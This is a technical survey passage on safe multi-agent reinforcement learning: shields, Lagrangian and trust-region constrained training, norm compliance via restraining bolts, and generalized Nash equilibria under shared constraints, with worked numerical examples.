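On the grid map, agents without a shield first learned to collide immediately, because a collision ended the episode and spared them the small penalty for each further step. The learned shield soon blocked this, and the shielded agents earned the most reward. In Overcooked, collisions carried no penalty, and unshielded agents were still colliding late in training. Adding a large penalty stopped the agents from learning anything useful. The shielded agents earned almost as much as the unshielded ones. The method can therefore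 find a workable shield in small, fully observable environments, but observing no collisions does not prove that the shield is safe in states the agents rarely visited.

### Requirements and guarantees

The guarantees in the table hold only while the assumptions in the second column are true and every action passes through the shield or obeys the masks.

| Type of shield | What the designer must know or have | What the shield guarantees | From when |
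|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every transition that matters for safety | No violations | The first step of training |
| Probabilistic, with a threshold per decision | The transitions and their probabilities | Limited avoidable risk at each decision, but no limit for the whole run | The first step of training |
| Probabilistic, with a limit for the whole run | The transitions and their probabilities | A total risk within the limit | The first step of training |
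| Robust | Samples of every action in every state, and either the graph or a minimum probability | A total risk within the limit, at the chosen confidence level | The first step of training, after enough sampling |
| Adaptive | The graph | Nothing during training; in most tests, about as many violations as with the true probabilities | No fixed point; the first update usually improves the shield most |
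| Model predictive (MAMPS) | Exact dynamics without chance, a backup policy, a recoverable starting state and control of all agents | No violations | The first step under the shield, even with an untrained policy |
| Learned | A signal after each violation, full observation and a safe joint action in every state | Nothing proved; violations fell to zero in tests | Observed only near the end of training |

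## Constraints imposed on average during training

A learned shield uses reports of violations to build masks. Other training methods use the same reports to assign a cost to each violation, and train the agents to keep their average cost within a limit. The designer needs no model of the environment, but the agents can still take any action at any time.

### What a budget allows

The usual model is the *constrained Markov game*. For a team with a common reward r, it adds a cost c, which depends on the state and the joint action, and a budget d. The team looks for the joint policy π that solves

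maximise Return(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to Cost(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over all the runs that π can produce. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, use this version, with one cost for the whole team. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, give each agent its own costs and budgets, and each cost depends only on the state and that agent's own action. In the game in which two agents are unsafe only if both choose 1, an agent's own choice doesn't show whether the round was unsafe. The cost then has to come one step later, from a state that records what happened. Both versions assume a common reward; agents that share a constraint but have separate rewards need a different notion of a solution.

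Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting. A team that collides in 1% of its episodes then meets a budget of 0.01 per episode. Over 20,000 episodes, it collides about 200 times, almost as often as the unshielded agents in one of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' navigation tasks.

Discounting loosens the budget further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a collision, so a team whose collisions all happen at that step could collide in 2.7% of its episodes and stay within the budget. Zheng and colleagues add up costs without discounting, so a violation counts the same whenever it happens.

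A budget suits costs that are tolerable in small amounts, such as fuel or delay. It also applies to the policy as a whole, which can be an advantage. In Heck and colleagues' two-room example, a budget of 0.5 rules out exactly the policies that exceed the risk limit. A shield that uses only the choices on the agent's actual path cannot do this.

### Putting a price on violations

The *Lagrangian method* turns the constraint into a price λ ≥ 0 on cost. The agents maximise

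Return(π) − λ (Cost(π) − d),

and after each round of training, the software adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (Cost(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the agents exceed their budget and falls while they stay below it. A fixed collision penalty is the special case in which λ never changes.

Gu and colleagues explain why this can solve the original problem. If a policy exceeds the budget, raising λ can lower its score without limit. If it stays within the budget, its lowest score is its ordinary return, which occurs at λ = 0. The policy that scores highest under its worst λ is therefore the best policy within the budget.

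Finding it by adjusting λ and the policy in turn is harder. Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1 and a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.1. If it takes the risk with probability p, both its return and its cost are p, so the best policy has p = 0.1. The agent's objective, however, is

p − λ (p − 0.1) = (1 − λ) p + 0.1 λ.

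The agent does best by always taking the risk when λ is below 1 and by never taking it when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, all values of p are equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose p = 0.1 over any other value.

If η = 0.3 and the agent finds its best policy in every round, λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.27 per round until it reaches 1.08. The agent then stops taking the risk, and λ falls by 0.03 per round until it reaches 0.99. The agent takes the risk again for one round, which raises λ to 1.26. Nine safe rounds then bring it back to 0.99, and this ten-round cycle repeats.

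Averaged over the rounds, the agent takes the risk 10% of the time, as the budget requires. But no individual policy does, and a designer who stops training at a random moment has a one in ten chance of getting an agent that always takes the risk. A smaller η makes λ swing less, but the policy still jumps between always and never taking the risk. The designer could store the policies from a whole cycle and pick one at random for each episode, which would meet the budget on average. Learners that change their policies gradually don't jump, but they can overshoot, because λ keeps rising as long as they exceed the budget.

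A designer who wants no collisions could set the budget to zero. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, point out that λ can then never fall, because costs are never negative. An exploring agent that takes the risky action in 1% of episodes would raise λ in every round. Policy updates grow with λ, so training becomes unstable, with sudden drops in performance.

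A very small step size hides this problem without solving it. The official software for MAPPO-Lagrangian, a widely used multi-agent version of the method, uses a step size of 10⁻⁷. If a team exceeds its budget by 1 at every update, λ rises by only 0.1 in a million updates. The method therefore behaves much like a fixed penalty, and the result depends on the initial λ. When Zhang and colleagues started λ at 1, agents generally did their tasks well but often violated the constraints. When they started it at 5, the agents were safe but did much worse at their tasks. A step size of 0.003 made λ respond to violations, but training was less stable.

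### Small steps within the budget

*Constrained policy optimization*, a single-agent method from 2017, doesn't carry a price from one round to the next. At each update, it considers only policies close to the current one, in what researchers call a *trust region*. Among those whose predicted cost is within the budget, it picks the one with the highest predicted return. Gu and colleagues extended the method to teams under the name MACPO. They prove that when the agents change their policies, the cost of agent i satisfies

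Costᵢ(new) ≤ Costᵢ(old) + Lᵢ + νᵢ Σⱼ Dⱼ.

Lᵢ is the predicted change in cost if agent i alone adopts its new policy, calculated for the states that the old policies visit. Dⱼ measures how far agent j's policy has moved, using the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between its old and new policies over all states. The last term covers everything the prediction leaves out, including the effects of the other agents' changes.

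The agents update one after another, in random order. Suppose two cars at a junction each learn from old data that crossing is rewarded, because the other car used to wait. If they update simultaneously, both may start to cross. If they update in turn, the second car calculates its expected reward using the first car's new policy. Its predicted cost doesn't take the new policy into account, so each agent subtracts from its cost budget an allowance for how much the earlier agents' policies have changed.

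Gu and colleagues prove that, with this procedure, the team's expected return never falls and every agent's expected cost is within its budget at every iteration. The cost guarantee can hold from the start only if the first policy is within the budget. The guarantee also requires tiny steps. The factor νᵢ is 4γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the largest difference that a single action can make to agent i's expected cost. For γ = 0.99 and M = 1, νᵢ is 39,600. If the last term may use up at most 0.01 of the budget, the agents' total movement must be below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough for one agent to change a probability from 0.5 to about 0.5004.

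MACPO therefore uses approximations that allow larger steps:

- It limits the average change in policy over the states the agents visit, not the largest change over all states.
- It treats return and cost as linear functions of the neural network's parameters, and the distance between policies as quadratic.
- It estimates all these quantities from samples.
- If an update still exceeds the budget, the agent takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward.

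The theorem does not cover this version. Zheng and colleagues note that the practical updates give no guarantee for any single run, and even the exact theorem bounds only the average.

Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots whose body parts belong to different agents, and on a task where robot arms put a peg into a hole. The agents had to stay out of unsafe areas. In five runs of each task, both methods started with unsafe policies and quickly brought the cost to zero or almost zero, while three unconstrained methods kept violating the constraints. MACPO reduced costs more steadily, and MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. Neither earned more than HAPPO, the best unconstrained method, on any task. MACPO also needs much more computation, which *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists as a drawback.

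### When one cost covers the whole team

In Gu and colleagues' model, each agent incurs a separate cost for its own violations. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that many constraints, such as avoiding collisions, depend on the joint positions of several agents and don't split into separate costs. If three robots push one package into an obstacle, each can learn from a team cost that something went wrong, but not which of them should have acted differently.

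Zheng and colleagues tested this case with three agents that push a package past obstacles to a goal. They trained each method six times and tested every trained team from 500 starting positions. The table shows the average return with one obstacle, and the percentage of test episodes in which the package reached the goal, never touched an obstacle, or did both:

| Method | Return | Reached goal | No contact | Both, one obstacle | Both, two obstacles | Both, three obstacles |
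|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 133.7 | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| MACPO | 49.3 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 105.5 | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| SafeDiSTL | 125.8 | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 | 16.2 | 3.5 |

With one obstacle, MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided contact three times as often as unconstrained MAPPO, but in most of those episodes it never delivered the package. It delivered the package without contact slightly less often than MAPPO did.

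Zheng and colleagues' method, SafeDiSTL, also adjusts a penalty weight λ but divides each violation among the agents. Suppose the package overlaps an obstacle by 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 metres at four successive steps. The method penalises only increases in the deepest overlap so far, which are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.3 metres and add up to the episode's worst violation, 0.5 metres. It then differentiates through the simulated physics to find how strongly each agent's action at each step influenced the package's smallest clearance in the episode.

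If these influences are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 1 at the last step, the agents' shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying each share by the increase of 0.3 and by the number of agents gives costs of 0.54, 0.18 and 0.18. These average 0.3, so the division changes each agent's cost without changing the team's total. The value of λ still depends on the undivided team cost.

The method requires either a simulator with differentiable physics or many extra simulations to estimate the influences. It also measures only the strength of an influence, not its direction, so an agent that pushes the package away from the obstacle can be penalized as much as one that pushes it towards the obstacle. With three obstacles, the method's lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian is small relative to the variation between training runs, and it avoided contact in 17.4% of episodes, compared with 21.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

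In a second task, four agents had to pass through two gaps without losing radio contact. SafeDiSTL reached the goal with contact intact in 43.9% of episodes and MACPO in 4.4%. MAPPO-Lagrangian kept contact in 56.6% of episodes, slightly more than SafeDiSTL's 54.7%. In a third task, agents controlled how many vehicles entered a city centre. All three constrained methods nearly eliminated overcrowding, but SafeDiSTL kept 71.4% of the unconstrained traffic flow, while MACPO kept 47.6% and MAPPO-Lagrangian 42.5%.

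### Constraining every state

Because SafeDiSTL counts the worst violation in each episode, a budget of zero would rule out violations at every step. A larger budget limits the average severity of the worst violation across episodes, so many good episodes can still offset a few very bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues require safety at every step from the outset. In their method, Def-MARL, each agent i has a function hᵢ that is positive when the agent is unsafe. The team minimises a task cost J, such as the distance to its targets, on the condition that hᵢ ≤ 0 for every agent at every step. Let h be the largest value that any hᵢ takes during a run. The *epigraph form* of the problem introduces a number z, the task cost that the team is willing to accept, and asks for the smallest z for which some policy satisfies

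max(h, J − z) ≤ 0.

Suppose there are three policies:

| Policy | Task cost J | Worst safety value h | max(h, J − 4) | max(h, J − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 9 | −0.5 | 5 | 4 |

Policy B brings the maximum down to 0 at z = 5, and no policy does so at a smaller z, such as 4, so B is the solution. Policy A has a lower J but is unsafe, and no value of z makes up for that. Because z is subtracted from J and not multiplied by the cost, the size of the updates doesn't grow with z, and training stays stable.

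During training, the agents learn a policy for every value of z. When they act, each agent looks for the smallest z that its own network predicts to be safe. In theory, agents in contact with each other must then exchange their values and agree on the largest. In six tasks with three agents, Zhang and colleagues found that this exchange made little difference. Between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe for the whole run without it, and between 96.9% and 99.0% with it.

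The condition covers every state, but the trained agents don't always meet it, because the networks make errors in predicting safety. A safety margin reduces the effect of these errors. In one task, raising the margin from 0 to its maximum of 0.5 increased the share of safe agents from 93.4% to 100%, but also increased the task cost from 0.102 to 0.127. Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy with eight agents and used it for 512. On average, 99.5% of the agents stayed safe, so two or three per run did not.

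Three small drones then flew through a narrow corridor. They succeeded in all 16 attempts with Def-MARL, and in 62.5% with a standard control method in which each drone predicts the others' movements. The result is encouraging, but with only 16 attempts, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for Def-MARL's failure rate runs from 0 to 0.21. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) extends the approach to agents that act in continuous time. Its baselines include MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and control barrier functions.

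### Norms as separate objectives

Legal and social norms differ from safety constraints because people can break them, and some norms apply only after someone has broken another. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule to keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind comes closer, a second rule requires the driver to slow down and leave more space in front. The second rule serves no purpose in a shield that only prevents violations. The methods below handle such rules, but so far only for a single learner.

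*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives the agent a second reward function that punishes violations, so each action has both an expected reward and an expected number of violations. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), such an agent considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the highest expected reward. If three actions have expected rewards of 3, 5 and 9 and expected violations of 0, 0 and 1, the agent takes the second.

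A *restraining bolt*, named after a device that controls robots in *Star Wars*, instead gives the agent extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a logical formula. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows how this goes wrong for conditional norms. The agent satisfies a norm such as "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" whenever it is somewhere else, so it earns the extra reward for doing nothing.

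In their example, a merchant earns 50 points for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it delivers to a market. It also earns r points for every step at which it satisfies the norm against cutting wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant earns more by obeying the norm than by breaking it only if r is above 103.1. But if r is above 60.0, it earns even more by staying in a bandit area until the episode ends, because it collects the extra reward for more steps. So no value of r makes it both obey the norm and do its job.

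*Normative restraining bolts* punish violations instead of rewarding compliance. In the merchant's case, this removes the upper limit, because staying among the bandits is no longer rewarded. Any punishment above 103.1 makes the merchant leave the tree alone and deliver its ore. The software tracks each norm with an automaton, which it resets after a violation so that it can punish the agent for breaking the norm again.

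The designer still has to find the right punishments by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, therefore treat each norm as a separate objective. They call a policy *maximally compliant* if, from every state, it does as well as possible on every norm at once. They prove that such a policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm, and that one exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms.

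Minimising the discounted number of violations can lead to more violations, if they happen later. With a discount factor of 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations after 10 and 11 steps count as 0.35 and 0.31. A policy that minimises the discounted number would therefore choose the two later violations. The minimum that the theorem guarantees may also be greater than zero.

If norms conflict, a maximally compliant policy may not exist. The *ordered* version of the method ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates how large each punishment must be to enforce the ranking. AIhub describes a merchant that has to avoid dangerous areas but also reach the market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. The merchant crosses one dangerous area because it would otherwise be stuck at the start, but goes around a second one even though crossing would earn it more. Because the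 agent learns a separate value for each norm, the designer can switch a norm off later by setting its punishment to zero.

The algorithm works only in small environments. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) used neural networks to apply normative restraining bolts to Pac-Man, and searched for suitable punishments by training agents and testing the results. They also criticized strict rankings of norms. If obeying a lower norm raises the risk of breaking the highest one from 10% to 10.1%, an agent under a strict ranking disobeys the lower norm, and it may also give up its own task to avoid such a small increase in risk. In their version, a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a slight loss on a higher one.

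### Constrained learners next to shielded ones

Adalat and colleagues included three constrained learners in their tests of contracts: Lagrangian versions of PPO and Q-learning, and constrained policy optimization. In all three, each agent learned independently with a budget of zero violations. The version with constrained policy optimization also trained a small network to predict the probability of a violation within the next 20 steps, and added that probability to the cost.

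In the two Lagrangian versions, λ started at 0, so the agents began with no incentive to be safe. Suppose the runner in the pressure-plate task broke the safety rule once per episode to earn its bonus of 10. Both versions used a step size of 0.05, so λ would rise by 0.05 per update and reach 10 after 200 updates. If an update follows every 128 steps, the runner would keep breaking the rule for about 25,600 steps. By contrast, the guarantee for certified contracts applies from the first step.

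Adalat and colleagues plot the constrained learners' violations and returns only as learning curves, but they list training times. In the warehouse task, for example, a run took 0.90 hours with ordinary PPO, 0.92 hours with the Lagrangian version and 0.96 hours with contracts. The last figure excludes the time spent searching for contracts before training. That search also requires a finite abstraction of the environment, which a constrained learner does not need.

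Constrained training also scales to larger teams than a centralized shield can handle. Zhang and colleagues trained up to 16 agents together before running out of GPU memory.

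## Shared constraints and generalized Nash equilibria

MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and SafeDiSTL all train teams that work for a common reward. But agents that share a constraint often have their own rewards. For example, three buildings may each be controlled to keep their own rooms comfortable, while their combined electricity use must stay within what the local grid can supply. How much one building may use depends on how much the others use.

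### When one agent's choice limits another's

In a *Nash equilibrium*, each agent has a fixed set of choices, and no agent can gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. Under a shared constraint, the choices available to one agent depend on what the others choose. If two buildings share 10 kilowatts and one uses 7, the other can use at most 3.

Keeping the ordinary definition and giving both buildings an infinitely bad payoff whenever they exceed the limit would make some overloads equilibria. If each building uses 20 kilowatts, for example, neither can bring the total below 10 by itself, so neither gains by changing.

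A *generalized Nash equilibrium* rules this out. Let xᵢ be agent i's choice, x₋ᵢ the choices of the others, uᵢ agent i's payoff, and X the set of joint choices that satisfy the constraint. A joint choice x* is a generalized Nash equilibrium if it belongs to X and, for every agent i,

uᵢ(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x*) for every xᵢ with (xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ) in X.

The idea comes from economics. Gérard Debreu introduced it in 1952, and he and Kenneth Arrow used it in 1954 to prove that a market economy has an equilibrium, as Facchinei and Kanzow recount in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2007). In their model, companies choose what to produce, households choose what to buy, and an imaginary market participant sets the prices. What a household can afford depends on the prices and on the profits of the companies it partly owns, so other players determine its options. In 1965, J. B. Rosen studied the case in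 which all players face the same constraint. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* (2023) shows that his existence theorem follows from Arrow and Debreu's.

Some economists objected that this is not a game. Ichiishi, in a 1983 book, called it a "pseudo-game" because each player must know the others' choices before it knows its own options. Facchinei and Kanzow reply that somebody can calculate the equilibrium and impose it. Engineers, for example, use such an equilibrium to set the transmission power on the wires of a telephone cable, although nobody is playing a game. The designer of a social law could similarly calculate an equilibrium and impose it on the agents.

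### One unit of capacity

Suppose two agents share one unit of capacity. Agent i uses an amount xᵢ ≥ 0 and gets the payoff

xᵢ − xᵢ²/2,

and x₁ + x₂ must not exceed 1. Alone, each agent would use the whole unit. Together, each does best by taking whatever the other leaves. Every split of the full unit is therefore a generalized Nash equilibrium, from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

These equilibria differ in how much each agent would still gain from extra capacity. That gain per unit is the agent's *multiplier* λᵢ, which here equals 1 − xᵢ:

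| Split | Payoff of agent 1 | Payoff of agent 2 | Total | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Only the even split gives both agents the same multiplier.

There are so many equilibria because the conditions give only three equations for four unknowns. The unknowns are the two amounts and the two multipliers. Each agent contributes one equation, λᵢ = 1 − xᵢ, and the shared constraint adds x₁ + x₂ = 1. Facchinei and Kanzow show more generally that when a shared constraint binds two agents, the equilibrium usually has others arbitrarily close to it, even if the problem is otherwise well behaved.

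Charging both agents the same price adds the missing equation. At a price of p per unit, each agent maximises x − x²/2 − px and uses 1 − p. Their total use, 2 − 2p, equals the capacity only when p = 1/2. If the agents can pay different prices, total use equals the capacity whenever the two prices add up to 1. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) compares equal multipliers to a uniform auction price and unequal multipliers to prices that discriminate between buyers.

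An equilibrium with equal multipliers is a *variational equilibrium*. The name comes from the variational inequality that it solves, which in this example is

(1 − x₁)(y₁ − x₁) + (1 − x₂)(y₂ − x₂) ≤ 0 for every feasible (y₁, y₂).

To a first approximation, the left side adds up the agents' gains and losses from moving from x towards y. Only the even split passes the test. At (0.8, 0.2), for example, a move towards (0, 1) gives 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.48, so that split fails.

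Rosen's *normalized equilibria* generalize the variational equilibrium. The designer gives each agent a weight, and the weights fix the ratio between the agents' multipliers. Equal weights give the variational equilibrium. If agent 1's multiplier must be four times agent 2's, the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.2, and agent 1 uses 0.2 while agent 2 uses 0.8. Rosen proved that, under certain conditions, each choice of weights selects exactly one equilibrium. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) describes the weights as a way to split the burden of meeting the constraint.

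The equilibrium that equal weights select depends on the units in which agents measure their payoffs. If agent 2's payoffs all double, its preferences and the set of generalized Nash equilibria stay the same, but the common multiplier rises to 2/3 and the variational equilibrium moves to (1/3, 2/3). Facchinei and Kanzow make this point with a similar example. The scale of a learning agent's reward is often arbitrary, and a common multiplier then favours the agent whose designer chose larger numbers. *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025) notes that equal multipliers have become so standard that many papers use them without mentioning it.

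### Dividing the capacity in advance

A social law that caps each agent at 1/2 replaces the shared constraint with two separate ones. Each agent again has a fixed set of choices, so the game has an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and the only one is (1/2, 1/2). The common price selects the same equilibrium, but under the law neither agent has to observe the other or pay a price. The law allows only a square of joint choices, which has half the area of the feasible triangle that contains it.

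With identical agents, the missing half costs nothing in the end. Now suppose that agent 2 needs less and has the payoff 0.2x₂ − x₂²/2, so that it never wants more than 0.2. The table compares the cap with two generalized Nash equilibria:

| Rule | Agent 1 uses | Agent 2 uses | Unused | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1/2 each | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.395 |
| Agent 2 takes what it wants, agent 1 the rest | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |
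| Common price of 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.51 |

Agent 1 would benefit from using the idle 0.3, and agent 2 would lose nothing, but the law forbids it. A designer who knew the demands could set the caps at 0.9 and 0.1 instead. If the demands change over time, the caps can change too, as long as both agents can observe whatever the caps depend on.

### Learning who should give way

The division can also be learned. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two delivery robots that meet at a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package. Either robot can yield to avoid a collision, but the delay does less harm if the empty one yields.

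Their method, LiRA, keeps the single multiplier λ of the Lagrangian method but gives each agent i a share ρᵢ of the penalty. The shares add up to 1. With N agents, a reward rᵢ and a shared cost c, agent i trains on

rᵢ − N λ ρᵢ c.

Equal shares give every agent the usual penalty λc. In the capacity example with identical agents, agent i ends up using 1 − ρᵢ, so the total is 1 whatever the shares are. Cao and colleagues prove a general version for convex games under regularity conditions. Changing the shares moves the agents smoothly from one normalized equilibrium to another. Every binding constraint stays at its budget, but the total reward can change.

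The software chooses the shares during training by copying the current agents and letting the copies train for a few updates. It uses the copies to estimate how a change in the shares would affect the total reward, then adjusts the shares and discards the copies. The estimate has to account for how the shares change both what the agents learn from their data and which data they collect next. In one of the four test tasks, every ten real updates required 16 trial updates.

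The table shows the average total reward of all agents with equal shares, with a separate multiplier for each agent, and with LiRA:

| Task | Agents | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA | Cost with equal shares | Cost with LiRA | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling buildings (reward in thousands) | 3 | −16.87 | −16.87 | −14.51 | 28.44 | 28.73 | 28.76 |
| Managing stock (reward and cost in millions) | 400 | −596.31 | −597.27 | −591.36 | 21.51 | 21.30 | 20.35 |
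| Harvesting | 7 | 42.73 | 44.73 | 50.27 | 33.24 | 36.82 | 68 |
| Driving | 4 | 49.72 | 60.94 | 64.26 | 1.017 | 0.890 | 1 |

In the building task, two of the three buildings were too cold, and the third tended to be too warm. LiRA gave the cold buildings shares of 0.395 and 0.387 and the warm one 0.218. In one test episode, the cold buildings used 37.6 and 32.7 kilowatt-hours less electricity than with equal shares and became more comfortable. Separate multipliers made no difference because all three multipliers started equal and rose and fell with the same district-wide cost.

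LiRA had the highest average reward in every task, but the evidence is weak. Each average comes from three training runs, or six for driving, and the runs often differ by more than the methods do. In the stock task, LiRA's gain is below 1%, and every method exceeded the tighter of the task's two budgets, which is the one in the table. In the building task, three of six small changes to LiRA's settings brought its reward below that of equal shares. LiRA also adds up the agents' rewards, so the result again depends on the units of those rewards.

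Zheng and colleagues divide each violation among the agents according to how strongly each agent's actions influenced it. LiRA may instead put most of the penalty on an agent that contributed little to the violation, if that agent can adapt easily.

### From quantities to policies

In a Markov game, an agent chooses a policy instead of an amount, and the constraint limits an expected cost. This change is small if the agents affect each other only through the constraint. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) studies this case. It includes buildings on one power grid and vehicles that share a depot, but not robots that can block each other.

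Altman and Shwartz introduced constrained equilibria for Markov games in 2000 and gave conditions under which they exist. *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025) cites a *strong Slater condition* as sufficient. Roughly, whatever the other agents do, each agent must have a policy that keeps its costs below the budget by some margin.

This condition is hard to satisfy when agents can collide. Blue has no such policy if it is trapped in cell 1 of the corridor and orange keeps stepping left. The capacity game also fails the condition, since agent 2 has no capacity left if agent 1 takes the whole unit. It still has equilibria, so the condition is not necessary for an equilibrium to exist.

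Even where equilibria exist, they may be complicated. Altman et al. (2008) note that equilibrium strategies in stochastic games generally must depend on the whole history, whereas a single decision maker usually needs only the current state. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) obtains a solution that changes over time by solving a sequence of ordinary games that penalize agents for costs.

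Random choices also matter more than in ordinary games. Without constraints, an agent that gains by deviating at random also gains from at least one of the fixed deviations it mixes. With a budget, that fixed deviation may not be allowed. In the earlier example of an agent with a safe action, a risky action and a budget of 0.1, an agent that always plays safe can't switch to always taking the risky action, but it can gain by taking it 10% of the time. According to the work on correlated equilibria, in which agents follow recommendations from a common source, a definition limited to fixed deviations is therefore weaker, because it accepts outcomes from which an agent could profitably deviate at random.

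Rosen's theory also needs the set of feasible joint choices to be convex, so the midpoint between two feasible choices must be feasible too. Independent random policies often violate this. In the game where only (1, 1) is unsafe, agents that choose 1 with probabilities q₁ and q₂ have an accident with probability q₁q₂. If that probability may not exceed 0.25, both (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) are feasible, but their midpoint (0.625, 0.625) has an accident probability of 0.39. Facchinei and Kanzow thought that in practice only linear shared constraints were likely to be convex in this sense.

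*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) makes a weaker assumption, that each agent's own options form a convex set once the others' choices are fixed. This holds in the example, where agent 1 may choose any q₁ up to 0.25/q₂. The paper studies when equilibria exist in such games and how to compute them.

### Why a price can fail

A common price selects a good equilibrium in the capacity game, but *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can fail in Markov games, even in a well-behaved class of them. In a *Markov potential game*, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected reward. The simplest case is a team with a common reward, where the expected reward is the potential. The feasible joint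 policy with the highest potential is always a generalized Nash equilibrium.

Their counterexample has one state, two agents and a common reward:

| | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 3 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2** | 2 | 4 |

If both choose 2, they incur a cost of 1. The expected cost may not exceed 0.5. The best independent policies each choose 2 with probability √0.5, or about 0.71, which gives an expected cost of exactly 0.5 and an expected reward of about 3.09.

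No penalty λ leads the agents to these policies. If λ is below 1, both choosing 2 is worth 4 − λ, which is more than the 3 they get from both choosing 1, so they always choose 2. If λ is above 1, they always choose 1. At λ = 1, both options are worth 3, but the best independent policies are worth only about 3.09 − 0.5 = 2.59, because agents that randomise separately often choose different actions and earn 2. The agents may therefore settle on always choosing 2, which uses twice the budget.

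With a shared coin, both agents could choose 1 on heads and 2 on tails, earning 3.5 and meeting the budget exactly. The *dual problem*, in which λ is set to minimise the agents' best penalised return, also has value 3.5. For a single agent, the dual and original problems have the same value (*strong duality*). Here they differ by about 0.41, the return the agents lose by randomising separately.

### Staying within the limit while learning

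An equilibrium describes where learning should end, but agents can violate the constraint on the way there. Suppose both agents in the capacity game start at 0 and each repeatedly makes the best choice given what the other did last. Both see a whole free unit and take it, so the total is 2. Both then see no free capacity and drop to 0, and the cycle repeats for ever. As with the two cars at the junction, each choice was safe only if the other agent kept its old one.

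Learning a price avoids the cycle, but the agents still violate the constraint. Suppose the price starts at 0 and rises at each step by a quarter of the excess demand. It goes through 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375 towards 0.5, while total demand falls from 2 to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. Demand approaches the limit but exceeds it at every step. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) analyses how fast learners approach a variational equilibrium under linear constraints, and *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) covers nonlinear ones. Such results usually need a *monotone* game. Facchinei and Kanzow explain that a game is monotone, roughly, if every agent affects its own payoff more than the others do, and they consider this a strong requirement.

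If each of n agents takes at most 1/n of the unused capacity per step, they can all move at once without exceeding the limit. Two agents that start at 0 reach (0.5, 0.5) in one step, and two that start at (0.7, 0.1) reach (0.8, 0.2). This rule is a kind of social law that limits how fast learners may change.

Alatur and colleagues let the agents take turns:

1. The agents start with a joint policy that meets the budget.
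2. Each agent calculates its best policy within the budget on the assumption that the others keep theirs.
3. Only the agent that would gain most switches to its new policy.
4. The agents repeat the last two steps until none of them can gain more than ε/2.

Every switch raises the potential by more than ε/2. With n agents, H steps per episode and rewards of at most 1 per step, the potential can rise by at most nH in total, so the procedure ends after at most 2nH/ε rounds. For two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, that is 240 rounds.

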